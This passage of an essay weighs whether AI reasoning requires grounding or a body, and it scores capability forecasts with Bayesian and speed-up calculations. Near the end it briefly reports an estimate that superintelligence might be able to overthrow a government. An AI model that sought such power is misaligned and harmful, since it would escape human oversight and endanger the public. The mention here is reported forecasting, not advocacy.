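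So the harm comes from overwriting what the model already knew, and researchers can prevent it. But preserving a model's reasoning is a much weaker result than improving it. Supporters of embodiment would predict an improvement, at least on spatial problems, and these studies provide no evidence that abstract reasoning improves. However, current robot data is narrow, and a few thousand recorded arm movements are very different from what a child experiences growing up.

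### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, separate two claims that people often run together. They define embodiment as presence in the physical world, which excludes simulated bodies. They define intelligence as four abilities, and ask what each needs:

- **Prediction** needs no grounding, because language models already predict text very well from its statistics.
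- **Motivation** needs grounding, because symbols alone don't make one state of affairs better than another.
- **Understanding causes** needs an agent that acts and sees what changes.
- **Learning from experience** needs feedback from outside the agent.

They argue that none of the four needs a body. Their example is a language model on a server that can use the internet, keep files and write its own tools. A person sets it the goal of earning a certain amount of money. The agent might try methods such as selling code fixes, compare what each earns, and do more of whatever works. The person carries out some steps on request, such as passing an identity check, but supplies no ideas.

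Software agents are a good test case because their actions have real consequences. Suppose an agent writes a program that averages a list of numbers. The program correctly returns 3 for the list 2, 4, but when the agent tries an empty list, the program crashes because it divides by the list's length, which is zero. No training text could have reported that crash, since the program didn't exist until the agent wrote it. Acting can also produce the rare cases that records leave out, like the detours that caused the models trained on taxi routes to fail.

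This fits LeCun's own definition of a world model as something that predicts the outcome of an intervention in a system. Here the system is a computer, and the agent can intervene in it without a camera or arm. By Harnad's test, such an agent also has a claim to ground the word "file", because it can find, open and delete files, but it has no such claim for "horse". A proof checker like Lean plays the same role for mathematics.

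But Ma and Narayanan's claim about causes goes too far. Astronomers understand why eclipses happen without being able to move the moon. People learn about causes by reading about others' experiments, and a model might do the same. Ma and Narayanan also concede that a body may be the only practical way to learn physical intuition, and that AI will probably achieve intelligence with a body first. They hold only that neither is necessary in principle.

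A critic can reply that they define "grounding" so broadly that nothing could count against the claim. In their account, human ratings, software tools and the score in a game can all supply it. They even say their conclusion stands whether or not text alone can ground meaning. If text can, every successful language model is already grounded. If a reward is enough, any program that learns to win at chess is grounded too. And they define intelligence to include motivation, which they say requires grounding, so an intelligent system without grounding is impossible by definition.

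I think this reply succeeds against the claim that intelligence requires grounding, at least as stated. It doesn't affect the claim that reasoning needs a body, since a software agent that reasons well would still be a counterexample. The reply also shows that a more useful claim about grounding would have to specify a kind of contact with the world that some capable systems have and others lack.

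Acting might add something that text and images lack by giving a model feedback on its own actions. Researchers could test this with two copies of the same text-only model. One copy would write programs or proofs, run or check them, and learn from the results. The other would train only on a complete written log of the first copy's attempts and their results. If the first copy then did better on new reasoning problems, acting would have added something that the log did not.

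## What each answer implies for capability forecasts

Whether abstract reasoning needs grounding affects which abilities we should expect AI to acquire late and how far more text and computing power can take a model. Each of the three possible answers leads to a different forecast.

If grounding is necessary, text-only models would keep improving on familiar kinds of problems but stall on hard new ones, and a hundred times more text wouldn't help. In research, AI would take over routine coding and literature searches, but not the thinking that produces new results. Better reasoning would come from better senses and better robots, so capable robots should arrive before AI mathematicians, or at the same time. Automation would affect clerks and customer-service staff first, then drivers and warehouse workers, with theoretical physicists among the last.

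If grounding helps but developers can replace it with more text, computing power or training, a text-only model should trail an image-trained model of the same size and catch up when its developer spends more. A developer that used only text would still automate research, but a little later. Capabilities outside robotics would not depend on robots. Office work would change before manual work, and the timing would depend largely on cost.

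If grounding matters only for perception and physical skill, text-only models should do as well as image-trained ones on any problem stated fully in words. AI would speed up mathematics and software research before laboratory research. It would become able to do jobs in order of how much looking and handling they involve, starting with programming, then video editing, then plumbing.

So far, AI's abstract reasoning has broadly developed ahead of its perception. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, remarks that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous open questions in mathematics, but can't be his video editor. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI needs good senses before it can reason abstractly. But it doesn't show that GPT-6 fails at video editing because of poor vision. Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers,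 has long blamed such failures on the models' limited ability to learn on the job.

### Scoring predictions that relied on grounding

In 2022 Yann LeCun gave an example of something he thought text could never teach. If you push a table, an object on it moves too. He argued that no language model, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn this, because nobody writes it down. *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, lists this among sceptical predictions that failed quickly, on the grounds that GPT-4 could easily reason about physical interactions a year later.

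GPT-4 isn't a clean counterexample because it had trained on images as well as text. ChatGPT in early 2023 comes closer, since it usually ran on the text-only GPT-3.5. *A Glimpse in ChatGPT Capabilities and its impact for AI research* (2023) includes a conversation in which the user asked what would happen if they pushed a vase 51 cm in any direction from the middle of a table one metre across. ChatGPT worked out that the table's radius was 50 cm and replied that the vase would fall off. It later added that a metal vase might survive the fall with a few dents. The question differs slightly from LeCun's example of pushing a table, but the answer shows the kind of physical reasoning that he thought text could not supply.

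LeCun may have been right that hardly anyone had written his example down, but his inference that a model can only give an answer it has read was weak. Plenty of writing describes cups on trays and passengers on trains, and a model can combine such descriptions. The example has also been public since 2022, so a correct answer from a newer model might just be recall.

A similar prediction did hold at the time. Soon after ChatGPT's release, LeCun held up a sheet of paper with both hands and predicted that the chatbot wouldn't know what happens when one hand lets go. According to TheWrap's *Do Chatbots Get Us Any Closer to Human-Level Artificial Intelligence?*, ChatGPT replied that the paper would tilt towards the hand that had let go, but it actually swings towards the hand still holding it. LeCun said he could invent a huge number of similar situations, and that "each one of them will not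 have been described in any text".

*Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4* (2023) reports that the model did well on a standard test of concepts such as force but failed on the same ideas in everyday language. In one question, a parent and child push toy vehicles off a table, and the parent's big truck lands much further away than the child's little car. GPT-4's answer was that roughly the same force on both would give the heavier truck more momentum, so it would travel further. This is wrong, because the same force over the same distance gives a heavier truck less speed, so it would land closer to the table. More likely, the parent pushed harder. A model that passes the test but fails here may have learned more about how physics problems are usually worded than about how objects behave.

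LeCun's broader claims about reasoning have held up less well. In May 2024 he said that language models couldn't plan hierarchically, by breaking a goal into smaller ones, and that they "cannot reason in any reasonable definition of the term", as PYMNTS reported in *Meta AI Head*. But it is hard to find a reasonable definition of reasoning that excludes proving the local smoothing conjecture. In March of that year, according to *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, he had argued that language models that write one token after another were not the way to superhuman intelligence. This now looks wrong for mathematics, but the question is still open for intelligence in general, since Patel thinks current models are worse than people at almost everything.

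LeCun's claims about physical skill have held up well. In the same interview he gave the examples of the dinner table and the 20 hours of driving, and he could still use both in *World Models* two years later.

### Forecasters with no view on grounding also missed

People who did not rely on grounding also underestimated AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. When the businessman Eric Schmidt predicted the result in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

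Todd also expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, but it had reached 94% by September. He attributes the error to expecting the benchmark to last longer and thinking there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. More generally, he was unsure in early 2025 whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue. These mistakes concern the pace of progress and have nothing to do with senses or bodies.

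One cautious forecast was right. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

If perception were the bottleneck, forecasts should have been too optimistic about visual tasks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* provides a rough test. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks in which models usually have to read a screen, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. So forecasters were too pessimistic about the visual task and nearly right about the mathematical one. This is only one benchmark of each kind, and recognising a button on a screen is easier than a physical task such as folding a shirt.

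Forecasts would be more useful for studying grounding if they covered both abstract and physical tasks. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) comes close to doing this. It names two tasks in each of five areas (playing games, logistics, video, game design and mathematics), and gives AI about an 80% chance of doing one by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing the other. If AI kept managing the harder task in mathematics and failing the easier one in video or logistics, that would be evidence that grounding matters mainly for perception and physical skill.

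### A worked Bayesian update

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to work out how much each observation should change the probabilities of the three answers. The forecaster multiplies each answer's starting probability by its likelihood, which is the chance of seeing the observation if that answer were true, then divides each product by the sum of all three so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

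All the inputs here are illustrative. Suppose a forecaster is sympathetic to the grounding argument and starts with 50% on "necessary", 30% on "replaceable" and 20% on "matters only for perception and physical skill". The forecaster then learns that the text-only DeepSeekMath-V2 reached gold-medal standard on olympiad problems. This would be very surprising if grounding were necessary, so give it a likelihood of 0.05 there, 0.6 if grounding is replaceable and 0.8 if it matters only for perception. The products are

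0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

and they add up to 0.365. Dividing by that total gives 7%, 49% and 44%. The table shows the same calculation for other observations, each applied separately to the same starting point.

| Observation | Illustrative likelihoods | Necessary | Replaceable | Perception only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| A text-only model reaches olympiad gold standard | 0.05, 0.6, 0.8 | 7% | 49% | 44% |
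| A model probably trained on images proves a famous conjecture | 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 | 46% | 32% | 22% |
| Home robots still can't clear a table | 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 | 52% | 27% | 21% |
| Image training adds 3 or 4 points on described scenes, and almost nothing once models reason first | 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 | 28% | 50% | 22% |

The two most famous kinds of evidence, the 2026 proofs and the clumsiness of robots, barely change the result. The models that produced the proofs had probably seen images, so the proofs are compatible with the view that grounding is necessary. We would expect clumsy robots under all three answers. The olympiad result has by far the largest effect, although it got less press than the proofs. Combining it with the last row leaves 3% on "necessary", 61% on "replaceable" and 36% on "perception only". The ratio between the last two depends heavily on likelihoods that are little better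 than guesses.

One way to go wrong with this method is to count the same evidence twice. DeepSeekMath-V2 also did very well on the Putnam, and if the forecaster used the olympiad likelihoods again for that result, the probability of "necessary" would fall to about 0.5%. But a model that can solve olympiad problems was already likely to do well on the Putnam, so the second result should change the estimate little.

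The update also depends on what "necessary" means. A defender of that answer can say that the indirect grounding in DeepSeek's training text is enough, which makes the olympiad result unsurprising. If the result's likelihood under "necessary" rises from 0.05 to 0.6, the updated probabilities are 47%, 28% and 25%, close to where they started. The claim survives, but it no longer implies any limit on what text-only models can do, so it is no longer useful for forecasting.

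A model can fail a question about physical action even when it knows the right action. *Part Grounding, Not Action Knowledge* (2026) showed eight vision-language models pictures of objects and asked what a robot should do with them. For eight of the objects the right answer was "push", and the models gave it once in 64 tries. They had answered for a different part of the object, such as the body of a camera instead of its button, and described how to pick it up. When the prompt named the right part, GPT-5 said "push" for all eight objects, and its accuracy over the whole set of 19 rose from 47% to 95%. The models' mistake was in choosing which part to act on, so a forecaster who had counted the first result as evidence that models need bodies would have had to retract that conclusion.

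### How a small physical share slows a whole job

Even if abstract reasoning needs no grounding, physical work can hold up a job that is mostly reasoning. Suppose a share p of a job needs physical or perceptual work that AI doesn't speed up, and AI makes the rest s times faster. The speed-up for the whole job is

1 / (p + (1 − p)/s)

A scientist who works 40 hours a week and spends 8 of them at the laboratory bench has p = 0.2. If AI makes the other 32 hours of work 50 times faster, they take about 38 minutes, but the bench work still takes 8 hours. The formula gives an overall speedup of 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/50) = 1/0.216, or about 4.6. If AI made the desk work infinitely fast, the overall speedup would only rise to 5. With desk work 50 times faster, a robot that doubled the speed of the bench work would raise it to about 8.6.

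The three answers about grounding differ on how much of the job AI can speed up. Suppose the scientist spends 20% of the week on bench work, 30% on new abstract reasoning and 50% on routine desk work, and that AI makes the routine desk work 50 times faster under every answer. If grounding is necessary, AI doesn't speed up the new reasoning at all. Suppose AI makes that reasoning 10 times faster if grounding is replaceable with drawbacks, and 50 times faster if grounding matters only for perception and physical skill. A mathematician, by comparison, might spend 30% of the time on new reasoning, 70% on routine desk work and none at a bench. All these figures are invented.

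| Speed-up for the whole job | Necessary | Replaceable | Perception only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory scientist | 2.0 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Mathematician | 3.2 | 23 | 50 |

The forecast for the scientist is nearly the same whether grounding is replaceable or matters only for perception, because lab work is the main constraint in both cases. The forecasts differ most for purely abstract jobs, so mathematics and AI research are the best places to look for evidence, and most of the economy is a poor one.

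The formula assumes that the mix of tasks stays the same, but a scientist who can analyze data with almost no effort might plan fewer and better experiments, which would lower p. Perceptual work can also stop being a bottleneck quickly once the software works. In a 2026 interview published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, LeCun recalls that basically every mobile speech-recognition system used neural networks within 18 months of the first papers showing that they helped. Unlike speech recognition, though, a robot plumber needs new hardware.

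The same arithmetic helps explain why economic forecasters have been right to expect little effect from AI so far. Patel notes that IT makes up about 1% of the economy, and well-scoped coding is a small part of IT. If AI made all of IT infinitely fast and changed nothing else, the whole economy would speed up by a factor of 1/0.99, or about 1%. Small effects on GDP are therefore almost no evidence about whether AI needs grounding.

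### What present forecasts rest on

On 13 November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

His argument depends on results being easy to check. AI advanced fastest in mathematics, where a computer or an expert can tell whether an answer is right, and Patel thinks AI research is similar because a new training method either lowers a model's error or doesn't. As evidence that the process has begun, he cites the evaluation organisation METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.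 Anthropic's models take images, so this doesn't show that a text-only model could do the same. But AI research involves no manual work, so for this job p is close to zero unless some of the thinking requires grounding.

The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. A supporter of grounding could argue that these are the abilities that come from experience of the world. Patel replies that AI research can make a lot of progress without them by trying large numbers of known ideas and keeping what works.

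Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation much later, with a median of 2040 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on 27 November. He gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, puts that chance above 50%. They disagree about whether AI can keep improving itself for long with a fixed supply of computing power and a roughly fixed supply of outside data, and Erdil thinks the evidence that it can is not strong enough.

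Erdil does not give grounding as the reason for his later date, but his argument leaves room for it. If abstract reasoning needs sensory data that AI can't generate for itself, a fixed stock of data would stop the process early. If developers can replace such data with computing power, the limit is much weaker. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will control robots that can do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed, so his later date is not a prediction that robotics will stall.

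In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.

LeCun's forecast, by contrast, depends on grounding. He told Gamble in *AI for the Real World* that "We're never going to get to human-level AI by just training on text", citing his comparison between a child's eyes and a language model's training text. The prediction is hard to test because the leading developers don't train on text alone. If one of their models reaches human level, LeCun can credit the images in its training data. The fair test would be whether a text-only model can do all the work a person can do at a desk, but text-only models are becoming rare.

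*From GPT-4 to AGI* claimed in 2024 that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and could soon do any job a person can do remotely. It said robotics might take longer, but argued that this wouldn't matter much because automated researchers would then solve the remaining problems, including robotics. Anyone who thinks reasoning depends on a body would expect the opposite order, with the body coming before the reasoning.

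### What video and robot data are worth

If grounding is necessary, video and robot recordings are the scarcest input in AI, because no amount of text could replace them. Even a developer working only on mathematics would have to buy them.

If grounding is replaceable, the value of images for reasoning has a ceiling. Suppose, for illustration, that an image-trained model reaches some reasoning score with $100 million of computing power, and that a text-only model needs $300 million to match it. Images are then worth up to $200 million for that training run, minus the cost of collecting and processing them. Their value would rise if text ran short. *From GPT-4 to AGI* estimates that a standard collection of web pages shrinks to about 30 trillion tokens after simple deduplication. GLM-5 was trained on nearly that much. The essay also cites research in which repeating the same text stopped helping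 after about 16 passes.

Developers have other ways to get more out of their text, however. Patel paid for a study of what improved the first stage of training between 2019 and 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress than better model designs did. The data improved mostly through more careful filtering and synthetic text. Each such gain lowers the amount a developer should pay for video as a substitute for text.

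If grounding matters only for perception and physical skill, video and robot data won't help AI prove theorems but will be very useful for tasks that involve cameras or hands. Those tasks could still be the largest market. In the example of the laboratory scientist, doubling the speed of the bench work saved more time than making all the desk work infinitely fast. The commercial case for LeCun's AMI Labs and Li's World Labs therefore doesn't depend on whether abstract thought develops from seeing and moving.

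Unlike ordinary video, robot data records the commands sent to the robot as well as the results. V-JEPA 2's success with 62 hours of robot data suggests that a small amount can teach a model a lot once it has learned from ordinary video. For abstract reasoning, a developer who wants a model to benefit from acting can get feedback far more easily from a proof checker or a running program than from a robot.
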